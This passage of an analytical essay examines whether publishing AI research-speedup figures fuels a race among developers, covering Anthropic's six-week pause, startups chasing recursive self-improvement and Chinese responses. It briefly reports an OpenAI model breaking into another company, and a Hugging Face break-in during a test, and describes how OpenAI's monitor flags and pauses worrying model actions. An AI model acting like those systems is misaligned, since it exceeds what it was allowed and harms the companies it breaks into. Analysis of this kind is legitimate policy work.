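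The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is more informative because no incident prompted it. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

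Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment and related projects. According to Nolan, the company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Anthropic was therefore not using every engineer it had to go faster, and it could move these people back if it felt threatened.

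Outsiders can't easily check any of this. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. That may be true, but a rival wouldn't want to risk its lead by relying on a whistleblower.

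Events in August show how easily outsiders can misjudge a company's effort. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI announced a slowdown a few days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, which may well have been under way when the article came out. If so, a reader comparing the two companies in mid-August would have missed that both were slowing down.

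### How much speed the companies gave up

A pause in one part of development can leave the rest running. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low.

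A six-week delay can set Anthropic back so little because it did not stop its research. Staff and agents can keep looking for better training methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The chips set aside for pretraining can do other work in the meantime, as OpenAI's did in August.

The other measure Anthropic announced that day may slow it more than the single six-week delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. According to Lifland, following this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic has adopted the rule only as an experiment, but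 the wait recurs with every new model and directly slows the loop in which better models speed up research.

These estimates come from a model of a process that hasn't happened yet, and the group calls similar figures for longer waits highly uncertain. The group also wants a much longer slowdown, which may make it less impressed by a short one. But it is hard to dispute the group's point that a company that postpones one training run for six weeks and keeps researching loses much less than six weeks of progress.

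Holding back a release can slow research even less, since a developer can keep using the unreleased model internally, though OpenAI's concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra may have limited its internal use. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The restrictions OpenAI placed on Astra in August hadn't delayed the public launch for long either, as GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks later.

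The record gives some support to the view that developers already race at full effort. Both companies showed they could hold back a training run or a product, but neither showed that its research as a whole had slowed by much. Axios reports that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, after both companies' summer pauses, saying they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

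### Safety work as the remaining reserve

A company that can't get more chips or people can still go faster by using less of what it has for safety. *L*, as defined above, is what remains after safety work, so cutting that work raises the company's limit. This is the main weakness of the full-effort objection. If developers really have no other way to speed up, a frightening announcement from a rival puts more pressure on them to cut safety work, because they have no other spare capacity.

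The size of the reserve depends on the kind of safety work. According to Lü, Anthropic disclosed in September that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. For research that AI itself drives, the share was about 12%. If Anthropic dropped all of its safety research, its other research would have about 6.4% more computing power. Even if progress sped up in proportion, which is a generous assumption, a year's work would finish only about three weeks early.

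That is a small gain for abandoning safety research altogether, so a worried company probably wouldn't cut this share first. The figure also covers only one week at one company and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. A share this low has much more room to rise than to fall. If openness does lead to public pressure or a joint slowdown, this share is one place where the effect could be visible.

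OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The system watches models while they train and use tools, and aims to warn staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Switching the system off would let OpenAI run about a fifth more of the monitored work on the same chips. But OpenAI has good reasons of its own to keep it on, since one of its models has already broken into another company.

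Time for testing is easier to cut. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow work on Astra in August until the right safeguards were ready. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the most rigorous version of these documents something to aspire to. How much time these documents add will depend on how much evidence the company requires of itself, and it could quietly require less if a rival seemed to be getting ahead.

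A company can also run every test on schedule but change how bad a result must be before it stops. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines two competing labs, each with private evidence about risk. In the model, the labs set their thresholds for acting on risk too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Moving a threshold takes no time or money and is hard for outsiders to see. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, which shows how much judgment can go into applying one even when both sides have seen the evidence.

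A published speedup particularly discourages pauses, because it makes a developer that pauses look likely to fall further behind. Suppose OpenAI stopped all its research for six weeks while Anthropic continued at the pace METR estimated. In that time, Anthropic would make as much progress as it used to make in about seven weeks at the low end of METR's range, or about 17 weeks at the high end. OpenAI would lose six calendar weeks in either case, but the difference in capability when it resumed could be much larger.

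Executives may also overestimate how much a pause would slow them down. If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic could start pretraining six weeks early in response to a rival and gain only a few days, which would not be worth losing six weeks of security work. But Amodei regards the delay as a substantial sacrifice, and companies act on their own estimates of what they would lose. Publishing how little a partial pause slows a company down could make rivals less likely to abandon one, whereas publishing only how much AI speeds up research could make them more likely to.

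So far, the two companies that published the most haven't visibly cut their safety work in response to each other. OpenAI announced its automated research intern in early September, and by the end of November Anthropic had delayed its next model and moved staff out of capability teams. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if openness fueled racing, but it's one case, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic may also have cut safety work in ways outsiders can't see.

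RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic had room for the delay because safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount and Chinese companies were falling behind. If that's right, Anthropic wasn't racing as hard as it could. It slowed down when its rivals looked less threatening, which it could judge partly because OpenAI had announced its own pauses. Developers that respond to rivals in this way may also push harder when rivals speed up.

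## How publicity draws in investors, newcomers and imitators

Companies already racing at full effort can't do much more when a rival publishes its speedup, but newcomers can still join the race. A researcher might leave to found a company, and an investor might fund one. In the 2013 model, going from two teams to five raised the risk of disaster far more than revealing everyone's capabilities did. Publicity could therefore do more harm if it brings in serious new competitors than if it only worries the existing ones.

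### Attention hazards

The term "attention hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which sorts the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as building a bomb with a fission reaction, because a capable developer may be able to work out the details alone. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to particular information, even if it is already in print. Someone looking for a way to do harm has countless options to investigate, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search.

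Most founders and investors don't intend harm, but they too have to search through many options. A research team could work on hundreds of problems, and a venture fund sees far more pitches than it can back. When a leading company reports that automated AI research is producing results, both have reason to look at it sooner.

Revealing a method saves work for a company that has already decided to automate its research, whereas attention affects which companies decide to do so. A developer can leave the method out of a report and publish the rest, but it can't remove the risk that a speedup figure will draw attention without leaving out the figure itself.

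Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might accelerate other developers, it also showed those developers that the evidence was valuable.

A published speedup can affect newcomers in three ways. The first is by showing that something is possible, which matters only to people who doubted it. In June, Anthropic described giving a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. A small company that thought such experiments needed a huge budget would have learned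 otherwise. OpenAI probably learned much less from the June figures. Its president, Greg Brockman, had said in April that OpenAI's models wrote or co-wrote a share of its code similar to Anthropic's, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

A disclosure can also point to a research direction. In the same experiment, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A careful reader might conclude that agents do best where a computer can score their progress, and start with such problems. In another Anthropic test, a model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. Anthropic warns against treating this as a real-world training speedup, but the result suggests a promising first project for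 a newcomer, without revealing how Anthropic trained the model that achieved it.

Publicity also affects fundraising. Many investors can't judge AI research themselves, so they rely partly on what leading companies report. A founder can put Anthropic's figures in a pitch and argue that a small team could get similar gains. This could work even if every AI researcher already knew everything Anthropic had published.

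Publicity can put newcomers off as well. In October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed its board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that such releases make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A free model takes away something a newcomer could have sold. A published speedup figure might also deter investors by persuading them that nobody can catch the leader. Weaker competitors on Kaggle gave up earlier when they could see the leaderboard, and investors might likewise give up on newcomers unless they think a small team can match the leader's speedup.

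### The exchange over training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo's case for openness led to a direct argument about these effects. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he predicted that companies would try to hide AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that frontier capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them. He expected this gap to grow once companies could use the hidden system to automate their research, leaving a few dozen people to work out whether it was safe.

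Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their best internal results once their models reached certain benchmark scores, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. He also wanted them to publish a safety case, a document explaining why the company believes it isn't endangering the public, which employees would be free to criticise online. He thought this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety cases, looking for misalignment and working on alignment.

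He had once opposed openness because he expected it to cause an intense race that someone who cut corners would win. By 2025 he thought rivals would race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thought people exaggerated this drawback, since the Chinese government would probably find out through spying and hacking anyway. His example was the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

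A commenter objected that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The commenter expected internal metrics, model access and accounts from employees to speed up other developers a great deal. This information and access would show them the right research direction, help them secure very large investments, and allow distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The commenter suggested that the disagreement might be about the size of this speedup.

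The size of the speedup would depend on which parts of the proposal a company adopted. Distillation requires access to the model, so a company could avoid that risk by publishing its benchmark scores but keeping the model private. It would also lose most of the outside safety research that Kokotajlo hoped for. Publishing scores alone could still influence research directions and investment.

Someone replied that people in the industry and investors "basically know what is happening", while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. If that's right, disclosure informs the public far more than it informs competitors. The same person also considered what would happen if every company had to disclose, rather than what one company would lose. The answer would depend largely on whether American companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind.

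Other comments in the thread raised effects that are hard to predict. Sharing might speed up the whole field, or it might reduce investment, because a company gains less from a discovery it can't keep to itself. Careful companies might also disclose more than reckless competitors and so help them. One commenter put the chance that public pressure would harm safety spending at 2% to 20%. The commenter didn't consider any of these points very strong, however, and thought transparency would probably increase such spending.

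Investors had certainly heard about automated AI research by then. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, written around the launch of GPT-5, quotes OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck saying that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop". But this was a remark at a product launch rather than a measurement. A large shareholder in a frontier developer might see internal figures, while a fund choosing between young startups probably wouldn't, so both sides in the exchange could be right about different investors.

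### Whether warnings have accelerated AI

If publicising progress draws people in, publicising danger could too, because anyone who warns that AI might take over the world is also saying how powerful it might become. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s and wants the world to stop building it. Yet according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), Altman tweeted in early 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and could one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. The article notes that one could read the tweet as trolling.

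According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Altman credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. The introduction was a personal favour, so it is weak evidence about the effect of public warnings. The OpenAI case is closer to an attention hazard, since Altman was describing his own motives and Yudkowsky gave him no method for building AI. But Altman could have exaggerated the influence of a prominent critic. Even if he didn't, other founders might have started a similar company a little later, because AI was already improving quickly by 2015.

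On a podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky recalled crying alone late at night over OpenAI's founding and thinking that humanity would "not rise above". He clearly wanted the opposite result, but a warning can draw people in whatever its author wants. Bostrom raised this problem in 2011, when he wrote that studying a risk could do more harm than good. He hoped that such work would reduce the risk on balance, but he presented this as something one likes to believe and gave no evidence for it.

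Critics can make the same complaint about scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. It describes a company using AI to automate its research, with one ending in which the race continues and another in which development slows. An ambitious reader could conclude that automated AI research is the way to get ahead. DeepLearning.AI's article complains more generally that scary scenarios may work if the goal is to frighten people or "persuade them to give you money".

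Kokotajlo argues for openness on the grounds that the companies are racing anyway and that without public discussion a tiny group would make the decisions. This is also a reply to the concern that publicity fuels racing, but it covers only companies that are already racing. It doesn't address people who start a company because they read a scenario.

In its June report, Anthropic said that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it effectively, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It also showed how much work its models could do, just as it was preparing to sell shares.

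### The spread of "recursive self-improvement"

Anthropic published the report on 4 June. It had gone viral by the next day, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) erupted on social media after the report, and companies took advantage of the attention. The Japanese company Sakana AI, for example, launched an RSI Lab.

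Some apparent reactions to Anthropic's report came before it. The article's examples include OpenAI's statement that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its systems, but OpenAI had published that sentence on 2 June, two days before the report. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that the lead developer of Xiaomi's MiMo model was already predicting in March that "self-evolution" would dominate the coming year in AI.

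As the phrase spread, people used it more loosely. Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* that in November, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement for the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Faridi explains the term as techniques that let AI systems contribute to improving their successors. This definition drops the requirement that the AI work without human help, so any developer whose AI helps write its training code already qualifies. An investor who doesn't know the difference could easily conclude that leading companies have AI that improves its successors without human help.

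The "self-improving" label also reached ordinary business software. In September the startup Autoheal raised $7.9 million for a "self-improving software factory" (Hinshelwood, 2026, *Autoheal raises $7.9M for a self-improving software factory*). A company selling software tools to businesses adds little to the race to build frontier AI, so counting every "self-improving" startup would overstate the number of new competitors.

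This kind of publicity gives investors reasons for doubt as well as excitement. DeepLearning.AI's article quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, who pointed to shortages of data and computing power, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw both sincere beliefs and some marketing in the report. The article itself describes true recursive self-improvement as distant.

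### Which startups came first

The first very large investment in self-improving AI in 2026 came before the June report. On 13 May, Recursive Superintelligence launched with $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent Alphabet, led the round with Greycroft, and Nvidia also invested. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reported that the company was four months old, with fewer than 30 employees and no released product.

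Recursive completed its funding round before the figures in Anthropic's report came out in June, so its investors didn't need them to be persuaded. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company's announcement described AI that "recursively improves itself" as the fastest route to superintelligence. The fund GV argued in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the industry needed new approaches to complement pretraining, and that Recursive had one in AI that learns to improve itself. Earlier publicity, such as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, may have helped attract investors.

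On 28 July, after the report, Recursive announced a $410 million agreement to run its research on Amazon's cloud over several years (Amazon, 2026). This was spending, not new investment, and the amount was less than two-thirds of what the company had raised in May. Recursive could have planned the deal even without Anthropic's publicity.

Mirendil is harder to classify. On 24 June, less than three weeks after the report, the startup announced it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, had left Anthropic in December 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). The report can't have inspired them to leave, and investors usually need more than three weeks to settle a round that large. But the report could have helped close the deal or raise the valuation.

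The founders presumably learned much of what they knew about automated AI research from their jobs. Bostrom notes that companies can gain a rival's information by hiring its employees, and founders who leave can also take their knowledge with them. Dina describes Mirendil's pitch as selling a kind of AI that the big labs build for themselves and don't share. If they shared it freely, Mirendil would have less to sell, so secrecy can attract newcomers as well.

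Discovery Loop is the case whose timing best fits the claim about publicity. Jeff Dean, a longtime leader of Google's AI research, founded it with three colleagues in August. On 2 December, Dean announced that it had raised $1.2 billion (*Our Seed Round*, 2026). Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet and more than 200 individuals joined. By then the company had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure.

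Even here the link is weak. Dean's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic's June report, and people who had spent years building AI at Google hardly needed it to learn that AI could help with AI research. The investors may have been backing the founders' reputations more than the idea. The report may still have made the pitch easier, but the announcement contains no evidence of that.

Dean added to the publicity by writing that, based on "various metrics" he didn't name, the company had at least ten times the productivity per person that its team had seen elsewhere. A new company that needs staff and money has good reason to publish an impressive number, and a rival's more careful estimate could look disappointing beside it.

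Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Autoheal together raised about $1.4 billion after the June report, while Recursive raised $650 million before it. Discovery Loop raised about 85% of the later total, so the apparent increase depends almost entirely on one company with unusually famous founders.

### Separating cause from coincidence

A rise in funding after a disclosure doesn't show that the disclosure caused it, partly because investors can cause disclosures. Transformer's article argues that AI companies need to show their best work because their valuations depend on investors believing they have a technical edge. If investors become more interested in automated AI research, startups will pitch it and established companies will publish figures about it. Funding and disclosures will then rise together even if the figures persuade nobody.

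Anthropic also released Mythos to the public on 9 June, five days after the report, so an investor who became enthusiastic that month might have been reacting to the model rather than the report. The later disclosures have the same problem, since OpenAI released new frontier models in September and November, when Anthropic's next measurements and METR's assessment came out.

Investors' private records would help more. Those of Mirendil's investors would be especially useful, because its funding round probably began before the report and closed after it. If the investors had agreed on the price before 4 June, the report can't have raised it. If they increased their offer afterwards and cited Anthropic's figures in their internal memos, that would be good evidence of an effect. Records from funds that rejected a startup in May and backed it in July would also help.

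Researchers could also compare startups working on self-improving AI with other AI startups whose founders had similar reputations. If both groups raised more money after June, a general AI boom would be the more likely cause. If publicity matters, its effect should be larger among investors with no inside knowledge. Alphabet, which backed Discovery Loop directly and Recursive through GV, didn't have to rely on publicity, because it owns Google DeepMind and could see automated AI research for itself.

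New funding increases the danger only if it changes the race. In the 2013 model, every newcomer has a real chance of winning. A company of 43 people may not have that chance, although Dean says Discovery Loop already runs experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations. If automated AI research lets small teams do the work of large ones, newcomers could become serious competitors much sooner than one would expect from their size.

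## How visible American advances have moved Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Chinese companies and officials were reacting to American AI long before anyone published figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Of the four clearest episodes since 2016, only the latest involved figures on automated AI research. In the other three, China saw a working system, which is harder to dismiss as marketing than a company's statistics about itself.

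### AlphaGo and the national plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google China, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China watched, and called AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment". DeepMind had described the program in *Nature* that January, so Chinese companies could see much of the method as well as the result. Tencent set up an AI lab the month after the match, and its own Go program won an international tournament in Japan in March 2017.

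The government took longer to respond. The State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017, 16 months after the match. The plan called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for AI laws, ethical rules and ways to assess safety.

The AlphaGo match can explain only part of this response. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had started studying a national AI strategy in 2015, and four government departments issued a three-year plan for the AI industry only two months after the match. The White House also published two reports on AI strategy in October 2016, which gave Beijing something else to respond to. The match probably made an existing policy bigger and more urgent. Still, Washington had not yet restricted AI chip sales to Chinese companies in general, so this is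 the one episode in which chip controls can't explain much of the response.

### ChatGPT and the Chinese models of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and didn't offer it in China. Baidu demonstrated a rival, Ernie Bot, three and a half months later, and Alibaba and SenseTime followed in April. Baidu could move quickly because it had been building language models since 2019.

New companies also entered the field in 2023. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced in February that he would put $50 million into building a Chinese OpenAI. Moonshot AI started in March and DeepSeek in July, and both later produced models close to the American frontier. These new companies are better evidence that a visible advance draws in serious competitors than anything in the 2026 funding record.

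The total number of models rose less sharply. Chinese state research institutes counted 28 large Chinese models released in 2022 and 19 in roughly the first five months of 2023, Reuters reported in May 2023. The yearly rate thus rose by about 60%, from a level that was already high before ChatGPT had any effect.

The state encouraged the companies and regulated them. On 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT appeared, the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Later that month the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, told officials to value the development of AGI and guard against its risks. The final rules, in force from 15 August, were looser than the draft and exempted systems that companies didn't offer to the public. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August, more than five months after unveiling it.

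A visible American advance led to regulation in China within months, which a simple account of racing doesn't predict. But the regulator was mainly concerned with what chatbots might say to the public, and its rules delayed releases without restricting what companies could train.

### OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It published charts showing that the model did better at competition mathematics with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each answer. OpenAI kept the training details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but rivals still learned that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it used.

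DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's o1-preview came out, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Moonshot released a reasoning model the same day. DeepSeek also gave away R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, so other companies no longer had to work out the method themselves. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes the American lead shrinking over this period from an estimated three years or more to months.

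DeepSeek had a head start on R1, so the roughly four months between o1-preview and R1 may understate how long hiding a method can delay a competitor once the result is public. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek might have produced something like R1 in 2025 even if OpenAI had announced nothing, but it's impossible to say how much later than it did.

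A Chinese government response to o1 itself is hard to find. Officials seem to have responded to DeepSeek instead, so a Chinese success may have influenced the state more than the American one before it. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on the day R1 came out, and Xi Jinping met him and other business leaders in February 2025. In April, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and called for self-reliance. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy followed in August and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

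### Self-improving systems in 2026

Chinese developers were already discussing automated AI research when Anthropic published its June report on the subject. In a March speech to policymakers and investors, Xiaomi developer Luo Fuli predicted a year of "self-evolution" and said she could see "an implementable and actionable path" to it, Chow reported.

The largest commitment came in the second week of September, three months after the report. Zhipu, a Beijing developer known abroad as Z.ai, raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60% of it, about 20 billion yuan, for recursive self-improvement, according to ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Zhipu plans to train each new GLM model in an environment the previous one helped build. Models would generate and check much of their own training data, turn real-world jobs into practice tasks, and improve the software that runs them.

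On 17 September Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, announced that a minimal version of the recursive self-improvement loop was working. Agents running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of moving a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto Chinese-made chips. The move took two weeks, and by the end the system handled 3.2 times as much work as at the start (Lü 2026, *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*). In one case, ifeng reports, an agent found that a step in the model's code computed the same quantity four times, and rewrote the step to run 1.71 times faster.

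Tang said that Zhipu was still far from full recursive self-improvement. People set the goals, built the tests that showed the agents what had gone wrong, and reviewed every high-risk change. Zhipu had therefore automated one part of AI research. Other Chinese companies seem to be at a similar stage. Leiphone's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an October survey of their work, concludes that nobody dares let AI alter a model's weights directly, but that everyone is using it to improve the systems used to build models.

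Chinese interest in self-improving AI extends beyond Zhipu. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which sets out a five-stage path to self-improving AI, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

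The dates only partly fit the claim that Anthropic's openness caused this. Zhipu's funding came after the June report, but a company would probably need more than three months to plan and raise that much money. Tang's announcement can't be a response to Anthropic's September figures, because Chinese media had reported it by 2:18 a.m. San Francisco time on the day Anthropic published them. The June report may have influenced what Zhipu called its work more than the work itself, since "recursive self-improvement" had become a phrase investors recognised.

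Zhipu was also more open than Anthropic about its methods. It explained how it built fast, lightweight tests for its agents, and one of the agents' fixes went into a public software library.

Lü's article on Anthropic's September figures predicted a different kind of competition, a possible "disclosure race". Once one company has published how much of its research AI does, a rival that stays silent may seem to be hiding something. Lü expected such a race to give the public and regulators better ways to judge the speed of AI development. Tang's post partly fits this description, but it contained no figure comparable with Anthropic's 26%.

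### Chinese readings of the calls to slow down

Anthropic published its June figures alongside an argument that the world should have the option of slowing down. Thirteen days later, researchers at a Fudan University centre for AI governance published a sceptical analysis, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The paper points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale on 1 June, three days before its own report, and argues that the figures also advertised the company's lead to investors.

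The Fudan researchers also doubted that a pause could work, because AI training in private data centres is harder to inspect than missile silos, and better algorithms leave no visible evidence. Negotiators might need so long to reach an agreement that the models it covered would be several generations old. Anthropic's ties to the American security services added to their suspicion. They cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos, including for offensive cyber operations.

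Much of this criticism came from Americans. The Fudan analysis quotes the investor and White House adviser David Sacks, the AI critic Gary Marcus and others. It draws on Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun for the view that Anthropic had exaggerated how close self-improvement was. A Chinese reader who accepts that view has little reason either to race or to slow down in response to the figures.

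The reaction was harsher in September, after Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, ran Qi's (2026) *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts argued that American companies and officials shared the aim of containing China. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua. A second *Global Times* article, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), discussed the appeal alongside Anthropic's plans for a record share sale and its enormous orders for computing power.

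These critics could point to Amodei's own essay, which, according to Global Times, said that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and supported continued controls on chip exports. Anthropic had already published an article in May urging the United States to slow China's AI development, as Fudan University notes in a separate analysis of chip policy. Anyone in Beijing who had read both could reasonably wonder whether Amodei and Anthropic cared more about AI's risks or about competing with China.

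The *Global Times* also left out evidence against its case. It cited a report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work, but did not mention that both Anthropic and OpenAI had by then disclosed their summer pauses.

American AI news reaches China quickly. On 8 September, Axios reported three Anthropic researchers' warnings about AI destroying humanity, and two days later a Chinese state news site carried the *Global Times* version (Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Beijing's doubts are about motives, which publishing more figures won't settle.

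### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese officials and scientists take some of the risks seriously. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right than to rush into disaster. The interviewer remarked that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor (People's Daily, 2026). In July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites this line as evidence that Beijing is willing to coordinate. MIRI, a research institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for such evidence.

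The strongest warning came in November, in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. Qing (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

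According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence.

Qing's essay recommends better monitoring, firm safety limits, and room for industry to experiment, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It suggests that countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. Its description of advanced agents that keep evolving by themselves resembles the debate that followed the June report, but the essay never mentions Anthropic, and Chinese developers had been talking in those terms since at least March.

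An earlier article on the *Qiushi* website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (Zhong, 2026), is much more clearly connected to an American disclosure. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had begun during a test. Within days Zhong cited the incident as proof that AI could escape control. Zhong called for faster governance and continued AI development, and blamed the American market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety. The disclosure made the danger more believable and also gave Beijing an argument for its own policies.

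On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. In September the security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as tools that could make it easier to find and exploit security flaws, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). He also warned of deepfakes that spread political rumours. A law written with those dangers in mind might do little to slow automated AI research.

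### What the chip controls did

American AI progress and export controls have put pressure on Chinese developers at the same time. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, so every later Chinese response has taken place under both pressures.

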